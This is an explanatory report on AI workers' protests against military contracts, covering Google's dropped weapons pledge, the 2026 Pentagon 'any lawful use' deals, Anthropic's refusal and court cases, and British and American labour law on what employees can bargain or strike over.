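The best-known attempt at an explanation is *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020). It surveys campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and compares them with factors linked to success in earlier research on expert communities that influence policy and on bargaining between workers and employers.

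Belfield thought four of the five bargaining factors had favoured AI workers. The workers were hard to replace, demand for them exceeded supply, their products needed constant maintenance, and they were fairly willing to act together. The exception was the structure of bargaining, because few belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield also argued that firms selling to the public, such as Google, have more to lose from bad publicity than firms selling to large clients, such as Palantir. This helps explain why part of the Maven work moved to a company less exposed to the pressure that had worked on Google.

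Belfield concluded that success had depended on scarce talent and a shared culture, and that both might weaken as the field grew. Nobody knew exactly how scarce the talent was, since estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. A small British survey found that 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. That suggests AI workers' threats to leave were more credible than most, though people who leave over ethics may be more likely to answer such a survey.

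The study's main weakness is that Belfield chose cases to illustrate the activism and did not systematically compare successes with failures. Scarce talent alone cannot explain why some protests succeeded, because Microsoft's engineers were also in demand in 2019 and their letter failed. The size of the contract and management's prior commitments probably mattered too.

In an appendix, Belfield treats employees as one of three "veto players" on military AI, along with managers and the government, all of whom must agree before anything changes. That describes a single company better than an industry, because Google's staff could block Google, but the Pentagon needed only a few willing suppliers. An email circulating a 2018 letter against Google's planned censored search engine for China made a related complaint, describing the fight against one project after another as "unsustainable ethics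 whack-a-mole".

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and J. S. Tan, examines a decade of collective action over AI and identifies three grounds on which workers claim a say: they are subject to the technology themselves, they want control over what their labour produces, or they know the system better than outsiders do. The Maven petition relied mostly on the second ground, while Palestinian employees who opposed Nimbus could also claim the first. These grounds explain how workers justify their protests, but not which protests work.

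Larger collections of protests have not shown why some succeed and others fail. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (2022), William Boag and colleagues classified 150 documented actions, then looked closely at several successful campaigns. Without a similar look at failures, it is hard to tell what set the successes apart. Public records also miss contracts that managers quietly decline because staff would object, and petitions that are abandoned after a few signatures. A stronger study would compare successful and failed protests by the contract's value, the share of staff who signed and the number of rival suppliers. In a position paper, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) judges that AI workers' resistance has lessened in recent years. This judgment is based on a reading of other work rather than a count of protests, though the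 outcomes at Google fit it.

### How long did Google's promise last?

Google removed the promise on 4 February 2025, a little under seven years after making it. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, reported that the whole passage on applications Google would not pursue had disappeared from the principles. Google's *Responsible AI* gives three reasons for the change: AI had become a general-purpose technology, countries were competing to lead in it, and companies in democracies should help to support national security. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier.

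The new principles keep a general commitment to international law and human rights. They also require Google to assess whether the benefits of particular work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 version applied a similar test to technologies that might cause overall harm, but separately ruled out weapons. Without that ban, Google can now assess weapons projects by the same test as other work.

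The promise had begun to weaken before then. Google had stayed wary of defence work after Maven, but Poulson reported in 2023 that the company had won a small contract to provide the Pentagon and the Army National Guard with AI for processing aerial images. Whether the contract broke the principles depends on details that Google would discuss only off the record. In 2026 Google went much further and agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful" purpose.

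Google's staff also had less power to defend the promise than they'd had when they won it. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) interviewed Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven. Laura Nolan said that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that after 2018 Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Staff had learned about Maven through one of those lists. Google therefore removed some of the means of organising protests while its promise was still in force.

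Google could rewrite its principles whenever it liked, without asking the employees who had fought for them. The principles lasted seven years, which is longer than most union contracts, including the four-year deals that Hollywood's writers and actors signed in 2026. But when those deals expire, the studios will have to negotiate with the unions over what replaces them, and both unions will be able to strike.

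## Why did employee protest not stop the Pentagon AI deals of 2026?

By the end of April 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Google had all agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI models for any lawful purpose. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter urging their companies to insist on limits, but Google's management, which had backed down over Project Maven in 2018, did not do so this time. This was probably mostly because the government had just shown that it would punish a company for refusing, and because nobody senior at Google is known to have threatened to leave. Anthropic did refuse, but its executives made that decision themselves, so its refusal is weak evidence of what staff can force a company to do.

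### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. Most of this history comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the order, the limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use.

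In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such terms allow more than they seem to, because the law has not been updated for what AI can do. Legal experts told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

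Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any veto over military operations. Pentagon official Emil Michael later told the court that Anthropic had expected the military to call for permission whenever it needed an exception.

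On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm that Friday to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

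### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She doubted that the government really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". MeriTalk reports that Lin's ruling also covers orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but it leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

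The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

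Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

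### What OpenAI and Google signed

Google's deal became public on 27 April. It covers classified work and lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both companies' contracts mention the uses that Anthropic had refused to allow, but treat those uses differently.

| Issue | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Appears to rule out certain kinds | AI "should not be used for" it without appropriate human oversight |
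| Autonomous weapons | OpenAI says it rules them out, but some analysts see wide loopholes | AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | No known duty to change them | Google must help adjust them if the government asks |
| Veto over lawful military decisions | None known | Expressly none |

Only OpenAI's surveillance term looks binding. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that it seemed to be a real contractual guarantee and that Google's contract had nothing equivalent. Google's contract says "should not", which experts say does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so unpublished clauses might weaken the guarantee.

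Even a binding term would do little for the employees who wanted it, because only the company could enforce it against the Pentagon, and the company would first have to learn of a violation. Classified systems run separately from a supplier's commercial servers, as the former Google DeepMind scientist Alex Turner explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Google's staff could not see how Israel used the company's cloud services under Project Nimbus, and they will probably know even less about classified military work.

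### Letters, a court brief and three resignations

The first open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", appeared just before Anthropic's deadline. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 in total on 27 February, while the Pentagon was still negotiating with both companies. The total soon passed 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and eventually reached nearly 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

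The organisers had considered why companies give in. If OpenAI expects Google to sign, it can expect to lose the business by refusing while the military gets AI anyway, and Google can reason the same way about OpenAI. Both might refuse if each trusted the other to refuse. According to the letter, the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). But the signatures could only show where employees stood, and executives were making the decision. The letter also had far fewer early signers at OpenAI, where it was needed first. Almost 400 of the first 450 signers worked at Google, and OpenAI signed a deal on the day of the deadline.

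At Google, Turner and a few friends wrote a separate petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. They asked Dean to do everything he could to stop any deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Many of them also opposed surveillance of foreigners, but left that demand out to improve their chances. Turner now regrets this, because the petitioners gave up part of what they wanted before anyone had started negotiating.

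Next, 38 employees of the rival companies, including Dean, backed Anthropic in a court brief that they signed in a personal capacity. They argued that the sanctions would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers openly. Lin cited the brief in her August ruling, but on a point that the government had not disputed, so it probably made little difference to the result. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name. Microsoft filed one, but Google did not.

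In late April, as news of Google's deal leaked, more than 600 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified AI work, a much bigger demand than the two limits in the earlier letters. Turner signed the new letter although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place. Signatures later grew to about 1,000, but Google had signed the contract within days of the letter.

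Few people resigned over the deals, whereas Maven had led to at least a dozen resignations. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had left over its deal. Turner left Google over its contract and knew of only one other person who had done so, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who wrote that "management has lost its moral compass".

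### One researcher's theory of leverage

Turner's campaign began in January 2026 with Google's sales of cloud services to federal immigration agencies. He wanted Google to end those sales after immigration officers killed two people. He thought another petition would fail because Google had already ignored a large one. He also thought management could accept losing 100 ordinary research engineers, but that a few people who led important teams might be almost impossible to replace. He decided he might need only ten of them, and then only Dean, who helped lead Google's work on its Gemini models.

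This is the same argument as in the earlier example, where a few specialists outweighed hundreds of engineers. Turner added a reason to keep the group small. If ten senior people agreed to leave together, Google could offer some of them a retention bonus of perhaps $15m each. Once two or three accepted, the others would doubt that the plan could work and might drop out too. Even paying all ten would cost $150m, and Google might not need to pay that many. Someone acting alone avoids this problem, but the plan then depends entirely on that person.

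Dean seemed a promising choice because in 2018 he had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Dean would have to leave Google to keep this pledge if the company signed an "all lawful use" deal. Turner also got several senior employees to signal that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

Turner then spent his holiday writing a 25-page proposal to give Dean something specific to demand. It would bar Google's AI from systems that attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and bar customers from using the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. It would still allow missile defence and the analysis of named suspects. A neutral auditor would check compliance with the weapons limit. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google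 would ask for the legal opinions behind each intended use and decline any use that did not meet its standards.

A proposed review body of seven senior Google staff would advise on military contracts. The chief scientist would appoint its members, with two seats for the cloud division, which sells the contracts. The body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but all AI employees would learn that he had from a yearly report. Google could also abolish the body after giving notice and disclosing any violations found. The body would therefore not have bound Google as a union contract would, but it would have made it harder for the company to abandon a promise quietly, as it did with its weapons pledge in 2025.

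Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but says Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not reply at first. One then referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon wanted every AI contractor to accept its terms by 8 July, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. The senior staff did not answer his last message, and Google signed a few weeks later.

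Turner's account is detailed, but it comes from one participant with a strong view of what others should have done. He leaves out most of what people told him privately, including what Dean said at lunch. He concludes that Dean never threatened to resign, because such a threat would have produced at least one binding restriction. But this assumes the threat would have worked. Dean might have threatened to resign and failed to win any restriction, in which case Turner's theory of leverage would be wrong. We therefore can't tell from the campaign whether one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal.

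Dean did leave in August, to launch a start-up with three colleagues. Pichai tried over several meetings to persuade them to stay, which supports Turner's view that losing Dean would hurt Google. No public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon contract. He left about three months after the deal, too late to oppose it by threatening to leave.

### Google's reasons

Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, according to Nolan. It also said that giving the military access to its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms was a responsible way to support national security. This became easier to argue after OpenAI and xAI had signed similar terms.

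Hassabis defended military work more fully in an interview that Turner quotes. He said the world had become more dangerous, people could no longer assume democratic values would win, and Google therefore needed to work with governments. When asked whether he had compromised, he said that "nothing's changed about our principles" and that the benefits of any work still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. But he had co-written the February 2025 announcement that removed Google's ban on weapons work, so at least one principle had changed.

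Wanting democracies to have good military AI is reasonable, and a company can't foresee every case in which a fixed rule would be harmful. Turner replies that Google could have supplied AI for many military purposes while excluding two. His better objection is that Google can't apply Hassabis's own test, weighing the benefits of a use against its risks, without knowing what the use is. This contract doesn't require the Pentagon to tell Google.

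Hassabis also doubts that formal safeguards work. He once sought a more independent legal structure for DeepMind, but Google refused. He later said that even a safety oversight board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". He came to prefer building trust within Google so that he would be "at the table" for important decisions. His influence did not produce a binding limit on either of the uses that most worried his staff, though he may have prevented something worse that outsiders never heard about.

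### Why the protests failed

**Rival suppliers.** Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Michael said the Pentagon would never again depend on one AI provider. A refusal by Google would have changed little for the military, as in 2018. But Google gave up Maven in 2018 even though rivals were available then too, so their availability can't explain why management acted differently this time. The fact that rivals had signed may have mattered more, because it let Google present its terms as normal.

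**Government retaliation.** In 2018 Google risked losing future contracts. By 2026 it had also seen the government try to cut a competitor, Anthropic, off from a large part of the economy. Anthropic feared the sanctions would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of its $200m agreement. Turner warned colleagues that Google was also vulnerable because it sold a lot to the government and faced antitrust cases.

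Suppose, for illustration, that Google saw a 30% chance that refusing the deal would bring retaliation costing it $2bn. The expected loss would be $600m, the cost of replacing 1,200 engineers at $500,000 each. Fewer people than that signed the April letter, so Google would have done better to sign the deal even if all of them had resigned. On the same figures, one person whose departure would cost Google more than $600m could have changed the decision alone.

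The threat had weakened by the time Google signed. Lin had suspended the broadest sanctions a month earlier, although the Washington court had since left the Pentagon's other designation in place. Officials were also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, despite having called the company a danger to national security. Google could have concluded that a supplier with a good enough model would survive a refusal. But refusing would still have been a risk for its executives to take, because the court cases were unfinished.

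**Layoffs.** A former Google engineer told Nolan that technology companies want to spend more on AI and hope it can replace some engineers. Companies therefore have less to fear when ordinary engineers threaten to leave. This helps explain why a petition has less influence now, but not why leading researchers, whom every competitor wanted to hire, did so little.

**Curbs on internal communication.** Turner gathered 250 signatures in a day or two despite the closure of Google's mailing lists, partly by writing privately to people who had put a heart on his messages in a DeepMind discussion channel. Secrecy about the contract was probably a bigger obstacle. Google never announced the deal internally, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of it even after it was signed. Senior managers had also told Turner throughout March that the leadership shared his concerns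 and would not accept "all lawful use" terms. People who believed this had no reason to act until it was too late. The Maven protesters, by contrast, had months to campaign before their contract came up for renewal.

**No threat to leave.** Management could ignore the letters at little cost unless it expected signers to resign. If it expected 1% of the April letter's 1,000 signers to leave, replacing them would cost only $5m. No senior Google employee publicly threatened to resign, including those, such as Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge.

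Outside experts did not add much pressure either. At a conference in Paris in February, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, told Turner he would try to get the organisers to support Anthropic. The organisers promised to poll their members but never did, and they issued no statement.

Retaliation and the lack of a credible threat to leave explain the outcome better together than separately. Retaliation made refusing the deals more harmful to companies, so only an unusually serious threat from staff could have outweighed it, and the few employees who could have made one apparently did not. Layoffs and closed mailing lists made it harder to organise everyone else, but even a larger petition would probably have failed without resignations.

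### What the protests may have changed

The court brief seems to have made some officials hesitate about Google. In March the New York Times reported that people in the Pentagon and elsewhere in the administration remembered Maven and worried that Google might withdraw again. A former official said that the employees' signatures on the brief had added to this concern. Turner, who recruited Dean and several other signers, takes some credit. This suggests that the 2018 protest still had some influence eight years later. But the evidence comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon signed with Google about six weeks afterwards. The officials' concern may even have worked against the employees, by giving the Pentagon another reason to insist that Google have no veto.

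OpenAI's management made a clearer concession. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Employees had objected, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, and OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before signing. Any of these could have embarrassed the company into acting. Bullock's later comparison suggests that OpenAI got better terms on surveillance than Google, where more staff protested but the public paid less attention.

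Google also withdrew from a $100m Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its proposal was among those selected. Google told the government that it lacked resources, but Bloomberg found records of an internal ethics review before the withdrawal. The employees' letters could not have prompted the decision, because Google pulled out on 11 February, about two weeks before the first letter. No evidence connects the withdrawal to a staff campaign. Managers may have remembered the Maven protest, or reviewers may have objected on their own.

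## Does labour law let employees bargain over what AI is used for?

In the spring of 2026, Google's management could ignore employees' letters about the Pentagon because a petition doesn't oblige an employer to negotiate, but the law can make an employer bargain with a recognised union. Within days of the Pentagon deal, staff at Google DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions. This would be the first union recognition at a frontier AI company.

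If the organisers succeed through the legal process, Google will have to negotiate with them over pay, hours and holidays, but not over their main concern, which is who uses its models and for what. American and German law give workers more say than British law does over AI that employers use on them, such as monitoring software. But in all three countries, workers have little legal power over AI they build for other people.

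### The union drive at DeepMind

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced in early May 2026 that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition. Nolan (2026) notes in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that nobody had balloted DeepMind's general staff. People who have already joined a union are likely to want it recognised, so the 98% is weak evidence of their colleagues' views.

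The workers wanted Google to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI. They also asked Google to restore its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that a seat in ethics reviews, or even on the board of Google's parent company, could give staff back leverage they had lost since Project Maven.

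Google refused recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) reports that the company specifically declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". The talks did not produce recognition, and on 12 November the CWU and its partner, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the tribunal that can impose it. A ballot was still pending when Steinhorn published *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) on 1 December, and there was no result by early December.

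Estimates of how many people the union would represent range from around 1,000 (Nolan, in May) to 1,200 (Steinhorn, in December). The two are compatible, because the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) said "over 1,000" and Computer Weekly reported "at least 1,000". The final number will depend on which jobs the CAC includes, but either estimate is a small part of Google's British workforce of about 7,000.

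### How a British union wins recognition

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily at any time. If it refuses, the union can use a statutory procedure, which the CAC explains in its guide *Statutory Recognition*:

1. The union writes to the employer and identifies the "bargaining unit", the group of workers it wants to represent. The employer has ten working days to accept, refuse or offer talks. Talks can last another 20 working days, or longer if both sides agree.
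2. If there is no agreement, the union can apply to the CAC. The employer must have at least 21 workers, and at least 10% of the bargaining unit must belong to the union. The employer then has five working days to give the CAC a list of everyone in the unit.
3. A panel of three decides whether to accept the application. If the two sides disagree about who belongs in the unit, the panel decides that too.
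4. If more than half of the unit are union members, the panel can declare the union recognised without a ballot. It may still hold one, for instance if it suspects that someone pressured people to join, according to the government's page *Ballot on union recognition*. If half or fewer are members, the workers vote.
5. If the union wins, the two sides agree on how to bargain, or the CAC imposes a procedure that the union can enforce in court.

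The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it considerably easier for unions to win recognition. Unions used to need evidence, often a petition, that most workers in the bargaining unit were likely to support recognition. They also needed yes votes from 40% of the whole unit, so not voting had much the same effect as voting no. The government's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) says both requirements ended on 6 April 2026, and a union now wins the ballot with a simple majority of votes cast.

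The unit has 1,200 people, so the unions need 120 members before they can apply. The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote. If 601 people did, 301 yes votes would win. The old rule would have required 480, or about 80% of those voting. According to Thompsons' *Trade union rights*, the Act also lets ministers cut the membership requirement to as little as 2%, which would be 24 people at DeepMind.

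Since 30 October 2026, unions without recognition have also had a right to seek access to workplaces, in person or online, to recruit. They cannot use it to organise a strike, as the law firm Ashfords explains in *A guide to trade union reforms under Employment Rights Act 2025*. A few days after the right took effect, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). An employer could try to block one union's application for recognition by recognising another that it finds easier to deal with. The reforms make this harder by requiring the CAC to disregard agreements signed during certain restricted periods. There is no evidence that Google is trying to block an application this way.

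The process can still be slow and end in defeat. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) declared in its *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the union was not entitled to it. Once the CAC accepts an application, the same union cannot bring another for substantially the same group for three years. The CAC's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application by the CWU and Unite at Google UK. That application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when a DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan that neither DeepMind nor Google UK recognised a union.

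### Why the duty stops at pay, hours and holidays

British law defines collective bargaining broadly, to include working conditions, duties and the allocation of work. The part of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* on statutory recognition expressly replaces that definition. There, collective bargaining means negotiations "relating to pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree to add other matters.

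Parliament created this procedure in 1999 as a fallback for when employers refuse to recognise a union that their workers want. It forces employers to discuss a few core subjects and leaves everything else to agreement. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* stays within that limit. It asks only for bargaining on pay, hours and holidays, and doesn't mention weapons.

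DeepMind's management has reportedly made the same point to staff, saying they could bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Steinhorn's account of this relies on union supporters. The argument is broadly correct about what the law compels Google to discuss, but the law does not prevent Google from discussing more.

The subjects on which bargaining is compulsory exclude even many complaints about AI at work. A union could bargain over software that sets pay or rosters, because pay and hours are covered. Software that reads employees' messages or scores their performance would be excluded unless it affected pay. The CAC can make an employer follow a bargaining procedure, but it cannot make the employer agree to a pay rise, let alone a weapons policy.

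### What a recognised union could still get

The best opportunity for the DeepMind staff may come before the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) makes its decision. Employers often settle once a union has applied, and the CAC reported 19 voluntary agreements during the statutory process in 2025–26, up from 17 the year before. Such an agreement can cover any subject both sides choose. If Google expected to lose the ballot, it might accept an ethics committee in return for more control over how bargaining works. But it could also accept the ballot result and bargain only over the three compulsory subjects, which would mean conceding less.

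A union that negotiates pay could also accept a smaller rise in exchange for a right to refuse military projects. If the 1,200 staff earned an average of £200,000 (an illustrative figure), a rise one percentage point smaller would save Google £2.4m a year. But members would then be giving up pay for a principle, so Olson's problem would return, and those who cared little about military work might reasonably object.

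Recognition would entitle the union to some information, but only for bargaining over the subjects that recognition covers. The union could ask about salaries but not about how the Pentagon uses Gemini, so employees would know no more about what customers were doing than they did with Project Nimbus.

The staff do have considerable structural power. Steinhorn says DeepMind has not had layoffs for years and its managers worry about losing researchers. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the drive before resigning over military work, argues that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their models need constant maintenance. But DeepMind has about a dozen other offices in Europe and North America, and some of them might keep the work going.

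### When could they strike over military use?

British workers can strike even if their employer doesn't recognise their union. The union needs a "trade dispute" and a properly conducted ballot of the members it would call out. As the law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the ballot rules in January 2026, in *The Employment Rights Act 2025*, at least half the members entitled to vote had to do so, and a majority of those voting had to support the strike. The union must also give the employer ten days' notice. If the union follows the rules, the employer cannot fairly dismiss anyone for taking part, however long the strike lasts.

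The harder requirement is that there must be a trade dispute, which has to relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, duties or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute, because the union objected to who would watch the match and not to its members' conditions. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have been a trade dispute if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

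That suggestion closely resembles DeepMind staff's demand for a right to refuse projects. It has some support from a 2003 decision, *P v National Association of Schoolmasters/Union of Women Teachers*, in which the House of Lords treated teachers' refusal to teach a disruptive pupil as a trade dispute over what their employer could tell them to do. But Lord Cross warned in *Universe Tankships* (1982) that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute merely by demanding that the employer write the union's wishes into the employment contract.

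| Demand at DeepMind | Would statutory recognition make Google negotiate over it? | Could a strike over it be lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI for weapons or prohibited surveillance | No | Probably not, because it mainly concerns Google's customers |
| An independent ethics body | No | Doubtful, unless the body mainly dealt with employees' own work |
| An individual right to refuse projects | No | Possibly, because it concerns employees' duties |

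No British court seems to have decided a case about AI, so these are predictions. The union would probably have its strongest case in a concrete dispute, such as one over an order to a named team to adapt a model for targeting. A strike called because Google had signed a contract in Washington would be much easier to challenge in court, and a judge could stop it before it began.

The wider campaign has also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. If they did this without a ballot, they would not have the protection that lawful strikers have. They could instead put more effort into other research, which management might find hard to detect, but this would take longer to have an effect and be much less visible than a strike.

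### American law on what workers can bargain over

In the United States, a union that wins a majority can make the employer negotiate over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958) that these are mandatory subjects, on which each side must bargain in good faith. Other lawful subjects are permissive: either side may raise them, but neither may hold up a contract by insisting on them. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law, decided in 1997 that hidden cameras at work were a mandatory subject. A US union therefore has a good argument that an employer must bargain over AI that watches workers, an argument that British statutory recognition would not give it.

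Workers have a weaker right to bargain over decisions about the business itself. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning and maintenance company had ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home over a fee dispute. It dismissed 35 workers without bargaining over the decision with their new union. The Supreme Court ruled for the company by seven votes to two, reasoning that bargaining over such a decision should be compulsory only where the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The company still had to bargain over the decision's effects, such as severance pay.

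The Court distinguished decisions that directly govern the employment relationship, such as work rules and the order of layoffs, from those that affect it only indirectly, such as advertising and "product type and design". It treated ending the cleaning contract as an intermediate case, because the decision eliminated jobs but depended on whether the contract was profitable. A decision to sell an AI model to the Pentagon looks more like a choice of product and normally eliminates no engineering jobs, so the case for compulsory bargaining is even weaker than it was for the cleaners.

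Google's lawyers could also try to argue that a strike to make the company drop the Pentagon as a customer is an illegal secondary boycott, in which a union puts pressure on one business to hurt another it has no labour dispute with. In 1980 the International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union that later won the ban on fully automated ports, refused to handle Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that this was an illegal secondary boycott and that the union's political motive did not excuse it.

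### Who counts as a worker

American labour law does not protect supervisors, defined as people who use independent judgement in tasks such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or responsibly directing others. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the NLRB indicated that someone could qualify by spending as little as 10–15% of their time on such duties. Many senior engineers lead projects and tell colleagues what to do, so their employer may argue that they are supervisors. The few specialists whose resignations would hurt the company most, and whom Turner had hoped to recruit at Google, are among the easiest to exclude from protection.

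The courts also exclude "managerial" employees, who make or carry out company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court put Yeshiva's professors in this group because they effectively decided what the university taught and whom it admitted. If AI researchers won real authority over which contracts their company accepted, the company could argue that they had become managerial employees and lost their right to a union. An ethics committee that only gave advice would carry less of this risk but have less influence.

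Britain has no equivalent blanket exclusion. A manager can belong to a bargaining unit if the union includes the job in its proposed unit and the CAC agrees that the unit is compatible with effective management.

### Is protest about a product protected?

American law also protects workers who have no recognised union when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". This protection covers members of the Alphabet Workers Union, which launched in January 2021 with the Communications Workers of America and admits contractors as well as employees. Google has no duty to bargain with this minority union, but it generally cannot punish members for campaigning together about their jobs.

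In July 2026, union leaders from across the country brought Google's executives a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). That spring's letter against classified military work had less than a quarter as many. Many employees may care more about their jobs than about military work, but signing the layoff petition was also legally safer, because job security is plainly a working condition.

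The leading case on product protests is *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953). During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court held that the station could fire them for disloyalty. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Court took a broader view of what workers may campaign about, and protected a newsletter that discussed the minimum wage and a state law on unions. But it added that at some point the link with workers' interests as employees becomes too weak for the law to protect the activity.

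An engineer who complains that a military contract forces them to do dangerous or degrading work therefore has a better claim than one who complains only that the contract will lead to foreigners being killed. This is odd, since the second engineer is less self-interested.

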